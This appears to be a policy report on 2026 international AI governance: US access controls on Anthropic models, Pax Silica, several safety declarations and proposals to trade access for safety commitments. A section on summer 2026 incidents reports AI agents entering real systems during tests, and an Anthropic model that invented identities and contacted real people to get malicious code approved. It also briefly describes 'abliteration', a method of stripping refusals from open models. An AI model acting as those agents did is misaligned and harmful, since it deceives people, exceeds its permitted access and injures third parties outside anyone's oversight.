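In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers got similar tools. The programme also supplied Mythos 5 to vetted organisations in June. The partners Anthropic named in its June account, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are all American.

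The programme also has foreign partners, but they waited longer for Mythos 5. When Anthropic announced on 30 June that the controls had ended, a group of US organisations had already regained access, and the company was still working with the US government to extend it to other partners at home and abroad. Anthropic did not name the foreign partners or their countries, so its announcement does not show whether they included any bank, hospital or power company in the five large developing economies. Anthropic had at first decided who got access, but by then it was making that decision together with the US government.

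Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Such testing gives a government its own evidence about what a model can do, although it is different from using the model to protect the country's banks. No comparable Indian institute took part in the testing that Anthropic describes.

India was discussing access with Washington the same month. Helberg mentioned critical infrastructure and the power grid in his remarks about India, which suggests that the talks covered using these models for defence. India may therefore have been among the countries that asked for access and waited for it. Neither government publicly set out a request or a timetable.

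Countries outside Glasswing still benefit from some of its work. If Microsoft finds a flaw in Windows, a bank in São Paulo receives the fix with its next update. The bank gets no help with software it wrote itself, or with a payment system that only Brazil uses. Institutions with a lot of local software have the most to gain from direct access, because American technology companies are unlikely to examine that software for them.

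Fable 5's safeguards can also discourage foreign users. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks and catch misuse, so a foreign ministry that used Fable 5 would have to leave its questions with an American company for that time.

### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025. The coalition is meant to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, factories and data centres, and to make its members less dependent on a few suppliers. Its members have signed three texts.

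| Text | Signatories | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 24 by November 2026, including India | Secure supply chains and trusted technology |
| Declaration on AI Opportunity, June 2026 | 35 | Policies for growth and investment in AI |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10, including India | Protection of technology and infrastructure |

India and Brazil were not in the first group to join Pax Silica, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. India joined on 20 February 2026, during its own AI summit. At the signing, Helberg said "we say no to weaponised dependency", referring to economic coercion of America's friends, according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*. Sixteen weeks later, the US government cut those countries off from Fable 5.

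Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Panama and several European countries joined the coalition in 2026, as Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* (2026) reports. The Philippines, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were already members. The coalition is therefore open to developing countries and does not require its members to be democracies. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa do not appear in the published lists, and it is not clear whether the United States invited them.

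At the June summit, Helberg argued that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" (Prokerala, *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership*, 2026). The ban on foreign use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was still in force at the time and ended five days later.

Pax Silica has announced funding as well as principles, but evidence of spending is hard to find. The State Department said in March 2026 that it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. The department has also offered up to $50 million for a system to verify AI-related cargo, starting in Panama. Neither project would give members computing power or models directly.

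Joining can be unpopular at home. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested in November against a proposed Pax Silica technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. Countries that host such sites have to provide land in return for access to AI investment.

Critics in policy circles call Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* acknowledges these complaints and adds that the coalition's membership is inconsistent, since Canada and Mexico are missing. Bean still considers the coalition well placed compared with other groupings.

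### The San Francisco Declaration

Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Helberg expected Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission to follow.

The signatories agreed to identify and protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The technologies include goods, software, components, knowledge and manufacturing capacity that hostile actors might steal or acquire. Critical infrastructure covers assets such as ports, power networks, communications and digital platforms.

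Each government is also supposed to enforce its own protective laws more strictly. Five proposed working groups will cover innovation policy, the use of AI in industry, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and AI security and resilience. The declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

The declaration uses "security" to mean protecting AI technology from thieves, rivals and saboteurs, which is not its usual meaning in the risk agenda. A model that helps a criminal in Mumbai, or one that escapes its test environment, is outside the declaration's main focus. The working group on AI security could take up testing, but nothing in the published accounts commits it to do so.

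India is one of the ten founding participants, so it will be in the group while they decide which technologies to protect. This matters because a shared list could restrict companies from countries outside the group. The signatories also support diversified supply chains and mutually beneficial access to new technology, which suit the Indian government because it wants more chip manufacturing and data centres. In June, describing his talks with the Americans, Krishnan had said there was a recognition that India needed to play a much larger part in the supply chain.

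India did not gain a guaranteed supply of chips, a right to use any model, or a promise of notice before another cut-off. The assurance that Krishnan reported in June does not appear in accounts of the declaration. India had five months to get that assurance into a text that the United States would sign, and apparently either failed or did not try.

If the declaration leads India to apply stricter rules to sensitive technology, India may also have to limit what its companies share with Russia or China, its partners in BRICS. No published account specifies what India must change. The governments left that to the working groups, where the United States will have the most technology to offer and the most influence.

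### Security, alignment and withdrawal

There is a reasonable security case for American controls on AI. Some models can now find and exploit software flaws better than nearly all human experts, and a government that learns of a weakness in one of these models may have only hours to respond. No international body could have acted in that time. The pressure on Anthropic also led to a repair and better testing arrangements, and the government lifted the controls once these were in place. It would have had little reason to lift them if it had only wanted to keep foreigners away from a valuable product.

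But the June order was a crude way to pursue that aim. It would have allowed an American criminal to keep using Fable 5 while barring a British hospital and Anthropic's own foreign engineers. Anthropic believes governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. The order came without a public explanation or written evidence.

There were also grounds to suspect other motives. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in February, after the company refused to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. But according to the same article, the government also required a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July, so its reviews were not aimed only at Anthropic.

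Critics of American policy say that Washington can withdraw access and that access depends on political alignment. Washington proved the first charge in June, when it cut off users around the world in one evening and foreign governments could only protest.

The evidence for the second charge is mixed. The diffusion rule did sort countries largely by their relations with the United States, though it never limited a sale. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026) reported in August that the State Department had prepared a letter telling the 35 signatories of the June declaration to choose between the American coalition and China's. The report does not show that the department sent it. At least one country, Kazakhstan, had by then signed up to both Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization.

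China makes the charge more broadly. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, accuses the ten signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" in the name of security. The group is small, but China now has export controls on AI too, so a country that switches suppliers still depends on a foreign government's decisions. The main exception is open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released.

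The June order applied regardless of a country's alignment with the United States. Britain, Japan and India lost access on the same evening as Brazil and South Africa, which are outside Pax Silica. Fable 5 later returned to users worldwide, and only Mythos 5 came back in stages, starting with American organisations. The sequence in which foreign partners regain a restricted model after any future cut-off will be better evidence of what "trusted partner" means than anything Pax Silica members have signed.

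## Safety declarations by small groups of states in 2026

Over seven weeks in autumn 2026, governments made three agreements about the dangers of frontier AI, all outside the UN and the AI summits. Norway and Finland launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September. A few days later, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. On 9 November, France brought governments and AI companies together to sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. South Africa signed the Norwegian and Finnish Call, but India, Brazil and Indonesia were not among the original parties to any of the three agreements.

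### The incidents of summer 2026

Developers test AI agents before release, sometimes by asking them to break into practice systems. In the summer of 2026, several agents entered real systems belonging to others. In June, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government system, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. The attack on Hugging Face, which the UN's scientific panel later described, followed in July. In August, the public learned that an Anthropic model in a British security test had invented identities and contacted real people to get malicious code approved, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*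 (2026).

The agents in these incidents were working for developers or official testers, not criminals, so a safeguard that only refuses requests from attackers would not have stopped them. The incidents therefore strengthened the case for letting outsiders inspect how companies test and for telling other governments when a test goes wrong.

The victim of such an incident may also be in a country that had no part in the test. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, signed the Call on 21 September and disclosed the Medicare breach two days later, about three months after it happened.

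Political pressure grew when researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX then called for stricter regulation of frontier AI. President Trump dismissed the fears as a conspiracy to help China, while Chinese government-backed media accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of spreading fear to help the United States. Smaller countries acted first, while both AI superpowers still opposed limits.

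### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, recruited at least one other leader by text message. Mark Carney of Canada replied within ten minutes, according to Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*. The signatories make separate demands of companies, governments and UN members in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026):

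- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. Qualified evaluators should get enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
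- UN member states should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The demand on companies is the strictest, but it needs a law to make the testing mandatory, and the signatories did not specify who would pass one. Most frontier developers are in the United States or China, and neither government signed. The demand on UN members is more ambitious but more tentative, since the signatories only asked them to "explore" an institution. Carney has separately proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints.

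The signatories also said that governments should strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits. A rule that withheld a model from all but a few allied countries would presumably widen that gap. But the signatories did not propose a way to measure it or a remedy if it grew.

Their promise on evaluation is more useful to a developing country. It covers the means to check a model, but not chips, models or money. South Africa's health ministry could cite it when asking Norway or Singapore to train its testers. Of the three agreements, only the Call makes fair access a condition of safety work.

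### Who signed the Call

The launch list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). Eleven of the countries are European, from Iceland to Moldova, and Australia and Canada also signed. The other seven are Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Zeff and colleagues describe the wider push for global controls as the work of a "club of Western presidents and prime ministers". That description fits how Støre recruited Carney better than it fits the final list.

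President Cyril Ramaphosa signed the Call for South Africa eight days after he asked BRICS for independent evaluation and mandatory incident reporting. The Call's demands are close to his own, so his signature seems to reflect settled policy. South Africa's participation also shows that a country could join without a frontier developer or a seat in the testing network. South Africa, Kenya and Kazakhstan signed the Call although they had also joined China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

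India, Brazil, Indonesia, China and the United States did not sign at launch, and neither did several rich countries with testing institutes, including Britain, Japan and South Korea. France did not sign either, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* pointed out, even though it was about to chair the Security Council's meeting on AI.

The Call remains open to other leaders. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission on 22 September, which suggests one more government joined within a day.

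### The American and Chinese incident channel

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the US and China announced that they would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and set up a bilateral channel for AI incidents. The two governments' published texts are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing still calls it AI.

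Neither government has defined an incident. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that before the summit the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. That threshold would leave out most fraud and many failures in hospitals or banks. EconoTimes reports that by mid-November public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what a government should do after receiving a warning.

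If an American AI agent left its test environment and entered the network of a Chinese power company, Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from the United States and might take it for an attack. A quick message could prevent that, but only if officials in both countries had already agreed on which events to report and how to respond. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two governments still lack these shared criteria. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hinder even this.

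According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the United States and China would use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". China's public summary listed neither subject.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI, but gives no details. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for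 American developers to keep their lead.

The two governments have not extended their cooperation on AI risks to include access to AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Depending on the final rules, a data centre in Indonesia or Brazil could lose Chinese customers over a dispute that does not involve its government.

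### What other countries can learn from the channel

Other countries should not count on learning much through the channel between the United States and China. Both governments describe it as a link between the two of them, and their announcements include no promise to pass warnings on. In the Medicare case, an American company's model entered an Australian system. If the channel had existed in June, the United States might have told China about the breach, but nothing in the arrangement would have required it to tell Australia. India or South Africa would be in the same position.

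China is the only one of the five large developing economies with this kind of link to the US government, and it has one because the US government is worried about Chinese models. A country that mainly uses foreign models may need warnings just as much, but it has less to offer in return.

The arrangement gives other governments a precedent. The United States and China, though rivals, accepted without a treaty or a shared testing method that a country should give notice when a model causes a serious incident. India negotiated directly with Washington in June over access to Anthropic's models, and it could ask for incident warnings in the same way. Everyone also benefits if the channel keeps the two rivals from mistaking an accident for an attack.

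### The Paris Call

President Macron hosted the Paris meeting at the Élysée Palace on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About fifty people took part, many by video. AI companies signed the resulting declaration alongside governments. It is the only one of the three agreements that companies have joined.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) has three parts. On evaluation, the signatories commit to a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. It would focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on models that escape human control. The signatories also agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols, benchmarking tools and stress test results.

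The part on responsibility contains the most demanding commitments for companies. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks. They will install mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use, which is when the Medicare breach happened. They will also support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments recognise that the law should settle who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage in another country. If they turned this into law, it would help, for example, a bank in Johannesburg harmed by a model from California.

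Developers also acknowledge the danger that people will strip safeguards from open-weight models. One method is "abliteration", which alters a model's internal workings so that it no longer refuses requests. The signatories want to address this while keeping the benefits of open release for research, innovation and safety. They do not settle how to do both, and the answer will affect every country that relies on downloadable models.

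The third part deals with alerts. The signatories want rapid warning systems, a shared way of classifying incidents and timely information on serious cyber incidents or losses of control. Governments will offer confidential channels for whistleblowers. But the signatories' only promise on the alert system is to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

| Subject | Call for Control | US–China arrangement | Paris Call |
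|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory before release, with independent evaluation | Exchange of methods, according to Bessent | Common framework; outside evaluation where appropriate |
| Incidents | Governments share reports of serious ones | Direct channel between the two governments | Common classification; rapid alerts |
| Dangerous models | States meet when a model crosses a threshold | "Minimum guardrails", without published details | Developers can shut models down |
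| Access | Oversight must not widen the gap; evaluation for all regions | None announced | Test methods and results more accessible across regions |
| New institution | UN members explore one | None | Possible cooperation mechanism for alerts |

### Access in the Paris text

The signatories want advanced AI to be "widely available to all", but they set out no programme to achieve this. Their most specific sentence on access is about testing. They recognise that existing networks, including the international network of testing institutes, can help make evaluation methods and results "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions".

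This is weaker than the promise in the Call that governments will ensure every region has access to evaluation. In Paris, governments only recognised a role that networks "can play". They gave the testing network no money or instructions, and none of the five large developing economies belongs to it.

The public repository is more promising. An Indonesian ministry could read how a model performed and download the tools to repeat the test, without joining anything. But the signatories decide which findings are too sensitive to publish, and they will probably withhold most results on cyberattacks. Repeating the tests would also require trained staff.

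### Six signatory countries or nine

Early reports of the Paris Call named six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the same six, along with ten companies and four civil society groups. The Dutch government's page, from the following morning, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain.

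The most likely explanation is that three governments joined late. The Canadian page, last changed on the evening of 9 November, says the declaration is open to new endorsements and the list is being updated. The Dutch page says all nine signed on 9 November, perhaps because its editors added names to an existing sentence. Nine is therefore the better count for 10 November.

Canada lists the companies as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Dutch list leaves out Sakana AI, a Japanese developer. It is unclear whether the company withdrew or the Dutch government omitted it by mistake.

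In the French and Dutch versions of the declaration, the signatories want urgent results on "verification", transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Canadian version leaves out verification, the only one of these that clearly implies checking what companies report.

The later signatories include Britain, which had refused to sign the Paris summit's statement in 2025, and Sierra Leone, the only African signatory and one of the world's poorest countries. Evidently, a government did not need a testing institute or an AI industry to sign.

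### Were the absent countries invited?

Signing either declaration costs almost nothing, and Sierra Leone managed it, so a lack of means cannot explain why India, Brazil, Indonesia or China is missing. They either received no invitation or chose not to sign. The published lists name only those who signed, which makes it hard to tell these apart:

- **India, Brazil and Indonesia** are on neither the launch list of the Call nor the two Paris lists. It is unclear whether Norway, Finland or France approached them, whether they declined, or whether any of their officials joined the Paris meeting.
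- **South Africa** signed the Call but is not on the Paris lists. It is unclear whether France invited it or whether it took part in the meeting.
- **China** signed neither. Its position on an invitation, and on attendance in Paris, is equally unclear.

South Africa's absence from the Paris lists is weak evidence that it was excluded. Of the 20 countries on the Call's launch list, 15 are missing from the Paris lists, including Germany, Australia and Singapore. A government could also take part without signing, as the United States did when Bessent joined the discussion. Macron described the participants only by their roles, as heads of state and government, company leaders, researchers and experts.

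Both texts were open to new signatures, so none of the five was formally barred from signing. But a government that joins later accepts wording that others have already settled. Støre's messages to Carney suggest that the wording of the Call, at least, came about through direct contact between leaders. A leader already in touch with the Norwegian prime minister can hear of a plan while it is still being developed, whereas others may first learn of it from the news.

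### Is the Paris Call too weak?

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticises the Paris Call for lacking enforcement power, and notes that the signatories set no shared risk limits. The text of the call supports CeSIA's criticism. Developers agree to help outside evaluators "where appropriate", but they alone decide when that is. The commitment to comply strictly with safety standards covers only those that national authorities have set or recognised, so it adds little in a country that has none. The repository and the alert system have no deadline, and companies that ignore their promises face no penalty.

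The gaps in membership are as serious. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers did not sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the US government did not, so no signatory state can fully regulate them. France, for example, can set conditions on what they sell there but cannot inspect a training run in Texas.

Supporters of a small start can reply that waiting for everyone would mean waiting for the United States and China. Støre told Zeff and colleagues that some leaders step forward and ask where they can "take responsibility, come together". A small group can also produce a text quickly. The Paris declaration came seven weeks after the Call, while UN members took much longer to agree on their panel and dialogue. The list of states grew by half within a day.

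Company signatures also extend the declaration's effect beyond its nine countries. If OpenAI builds a reliable way to shut down an agent during training, that method protects government websites in Brazil as well as in France, whether or not Brazil signs. A public repository also benefits countries that have not signed.

This defence is strong for safeguards inside companies and for published results, but weak for alerts, because a warning helps only those who receive it. The agents of summer 2026 entered systems wherever they found a way in, and the next victim could well be a ministry in Jakarta or a power company in Durban. The Paris text does not guarantee that the developer or a signatory government would warn either of them. The signatories could easily correct this by letting any government, whether or not it has signed, name a contact to receive warnings.

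## Proposals to trade access for safety commitments

Several researchers have proposed that states accept testing, security rules or limits on AI development in return for computing power, models or money. No group of governments has adopted such a bargain, although the American chip rule of January 2025 contained a small one, which let a country double its cap on chip imports by signing a security agreement.

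Researchers use the term "benefit sharing" for what a leading country offers in such a deal. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three forms it could take. The country could supply what developers need, such as chips, data and trained people. It could give access to finished models through subsidised services or free downloads. Or it could share money, from taxes on AI profits or from a fund that owns shares in AI companies. Money is the most flexible because the receiving government can spend it on whatever it needs most, including things unrelated to AI.

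Some benefit sharing needs no conditions. Dennis and colleagues think rich countries could immediately pay for internet infrastructure and for narrow applications in health or farming, which carry little risk. Advanced chips and frontier models are harder to share safely, so most proposals to trade access for safety commitments focus on them.

### Four proposed bargains

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies use their control of the chip supply chain to start an international agreement. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, keep dangerous systems away from non-members, and share the benefits of AI, especially with members in the Global South. The shared benefits would compensate countries for taking on the other two commitments. O'Keefe wants the receiving countries to help design the agreement from the start and to choose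 which benefits they receive.

*Domestic Frontier AI Regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a scheme that builds on existing export controls. A new agency would write safety rules and check compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear facilities. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", producing countries would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that followed those rules. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the supply chain, so few other governments would have to agree. Stockpiles would be of little use because chips go out of date within a few years, so the threat of losing supplies would remain strong.

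Two proposals from 2026 give more weight to developing countries' needs. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) proposes binding rules only for loss of control and for biological, cyber and military misuse. The rules would cover systems that exceed a threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ training operations and show abilities well beyond those of earlier models. Governments would negotiate these rules together with access commitments in the UN's Global Dialogue, and would keep control of all other matters.

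*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues against simply restricting open-weight models. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, would instead build many of the safeguards into chips, which would record or limit what people run on them. An international body would supervise the system.

| Proposal | What states accept | What they receive | Who checks | What happens on breach |
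|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | Safety rules and controls on exports to non-members | Subsidised models, computing power to run them, training or cash | International experts, other members and powerful states' intelligence services | Expulsion and loss of frontier chips and software |
| Belfield | Safety rules and tracking of advanced chips | Permission to buy these chips in bulk | A new international AI agency | No purchases until the state complies |
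| Stauffacher | Binding rules on extreme risks | Help adapting open models, regional computing centres and publicly funded models | The UN's scientific panel reviews the threshold; no inspector named | No penalty specified |
| Gomes | Safeguards in hardware and software | Open models and shared computing power | A body similar to the IAEA | Repeat violators lose the shared computing power |

A Chinese-led report by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also combines technology transfer and development funds with IAEA-style monitoring, but places them under the UN. Such a bargain therefore has some support on both sides of the US–China rivalry, though the two sides would put different governments in charge.

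### When a country should join

A government has reason to join if what it gains exceeds what it gives up:

*A* + *R* > *C* + *F*

Here *A* is the value of the access it gains, *R* is the value of the risk it avoids, *C* is the cost of compliance, and *F* is the value of the future options it gives up, such as building its own frontier models.

*A* and *R* should count only the difference that joining makes. If a country can download a similar Chinese model for free, *A* is small. An export control makes *A* larger without giving the country anything new, because the country now needs the agreement to obtain chips it could previously buy without it. *R* excludes any protection the country would get from members' restraint even if it stayed out. The chance to get that protection without joining tempts the country to leave the restraint to others.

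The numbers below are invented to show how the condition works, and all amounts cover ten years. The large economy has a 20% chance of building a frontier industry worth $100 billion, so an agreement that rules this out costs it $20 billion in expected value. Testing and security rules alone would reduce the chance only to 18%, at an expected cost of $2 billion.

| Illustrative values | Small country, limits on development | Large economy, limits on development | Large economy, testing and security only |
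|---|---|---|---|
| Access gained (*A*) | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Risk avoided (*R*) | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Cost of compliance (*C*) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Options given up (*F*) | 0.5 | 20 | 2 |
| Total gain against total cost | 3.5 against 1.5 | 16 against 23 | 16 against 5 |
| Joins? | Yes | No | Yes |

The large economy refuses the limits on development even though it is offered four times as much access as the small country. It would accept only if the access were worth more than $19 billion. If it thought there was only an even chance that the others would keep their promise, they would have to promise more than $38 billion. The small country would still join at those odds, because half of the $3 billion it is offered is more than the $1 billion it needs.

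Asking a large economy for a smaller commitment can work better than offering it more access in return. India might accept outside testing in return for a moderate amount of computing power, but want far more for a promise never to train a frontier model. China would want even more for that promise because it already has a frontier industry to lose.

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on American strategy, also distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power. A provider can share benefits by subsidising access to a model while keeping control of it. Sharing power would mean giving a country a binding vote on how developers may use the most advanced models. That may be the only offer that would persuade China to stop its own most advanced work, since the vote would replace some of the influence a country loses by giving up its own programme.

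### India and the nuclear treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the usual model for these proposals. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA inspections. In return, the parties agreed in Article IV to cooperate on peaceful nuclear technology. The five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967, including China, could keep their weapons but had to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith.

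India had not tested a weapon by then, so it could join only by giving up the option of nuclear weapons for good. It declined and called the treaty discriminatory. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 1992 its members agreed to supply only countries that opened all their nuclear facilities to inspectors. India refused. It built most of its reactors itself, had trouble getting enough uranium, and tested weapons again in 1998.

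In September 2008, after lobbying by the United States, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule against nuclear exports to countries that do not accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities. India agreed to inspections at 14 of the 22 power reactors it had built or was building, and repeated its voluntary promise not to test nuclear weapons. It kept its weapons and left the other eight reactors uninspected. By waiting 34 years after its first test, India obtained better terms than the Non-Proliferation Treaty had offered it.

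Those years were expensive, and few countries could have managed them. But for a large country with its own scientists, losing access made staying out harder without making membership attractive. Indian officials may well expect the same of an AI agreement, and so prefer to build the capability first and negotiate later.

The other four large developing economies did join the treaty, some late. Indonesia ratified it in 1979. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear weapons before joining in 1991, China joined as a recognised nuclear power in 1992, and Brazil followed in 1998. Brazil still enriches its own uranium, which the treaty allows under inspection. An AI agreement that let countries keep a valuable civilian industry would similarly require them to give up fewer options.

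Stauffacher reports that many in the Global South think the nuclear powers delivered too little of the access promised in Article IV of the treaty, and concludes that access to AI would have to be "real, funded, and early". A country that had accepted inspections in exchange for a vague promise could do little when the help fell short.

### The ozone fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries with low consumption got ten extra years to comply. Members also agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries outside the agreement.

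China and India still stayed out. Hundreds of millions of their people did not yet own a refrigerator, and both governments objected to paying for damage that rich countries had mostly caused. Expanded CFC production in the two countries could have cancelled out much of the reduction elsewhere.

In London in 1990, members created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, such as those of refitting a factory to use a different chemical. They budgeted $160 million for the first three years and promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developed and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that controls the money. Rich countries' contributions follow a set scale, whereas contributions to the UN's proposed AI fund would be voluntary.

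The extra money was small for countries the size of China and India, so it cannot be the only reason they joined. The trade restrictions also mattered, and so did the growing availability of substitutes for CFCs. A factory could switch chemicals and continue making refrigerators, so joining closed off few future options for either country. Even so, Indian companies complained that foreign patent holders asked too much for the new technology, and the fund could not force the patent holders to sell it.

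The fund is a good model for financing AI testing and security, because the costs are fairly easy to measure. A similar fund could pay evaluators' salaries or protect a data centre against theft. The model is weaker for limits on frontier development, since no substitute for frontier AI would give a country the same economic and military advantages.

### Indonesia's flu samples

In the influenza case, Indonesia, a developing country, had virus samples that rich countries needed. Countries had long sent flu samples free of charge to laboratories coordinated by the World Health Organization (WHO), and companies used the viruses to develop vaccines. By 2007 Indonesia had more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country. Its government learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without permission. Indonesia was unlikely to be able to buy enough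 of such a vaccine in a pandemic, because richer countries could reserve the supply in advance.

Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 samples and demanded a share of the benefits. Withholding them made it harder for scientists to notice whether the virus was becoming more dangerous to people, including Indonesians. Critics called the refusal reckless, but it started negotiations after years of polite requests had failed to do so.

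Under rules that WHO members adopted in 2011, a vaccine maker that receives samples of potentially pandemic flu viruses from the network must sign a contract and choose at least two commitments from a list. It can, for instance, donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it is made, or reserve at least 10% for sale at affordable prices. Manufacturers that use the network also pay a total of about $28 million a year towards its work. The contracts bind companies directly, which would be useful for AI because companies own the models. But most of the vaccine commitments apply only once a pandemic begins, when governments will be under the most pressure to keep supplies at home.

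*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares AI benefit sharing with another such deal, the Nagoya Protocol, under which countries can ask for a share of the benefits when others use their genetic resources. Large developing economies could offer AI developers local data, incident reports, skilled testers and many customers. Most of these are weaker bargaining tools than Indonesia's virus samples, because a developer can pay for translations or release a model without testing it in Indonesian. Access to the Indian or Brazilian market is harder to replace, so their governments could ask for more in return for it.

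### Conditions as a form of control

A government that receives AI with conditions attached may suspect that the conditions are the real purpose of the offer. Dennis and colleagues describe two ways a leading state could use access as leverage. It could restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then demand concessions for easing the restriction. Or it could share generously at first, wait until other countries' public services depended on its models, then threaten to withdraw the models. Even sincere safety conditions, such as a requirement for monitoring devices in chips, would limit what a country could do with its own computers.

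The choice of founding members could make this worse. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, and accepts that critics may find the chip agreement unfair for the same reasons as the nuclear treaty. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a limit that NATO members and China sign first, and expects them to press other states to follow. In either case, India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa would have no part in the original deal.

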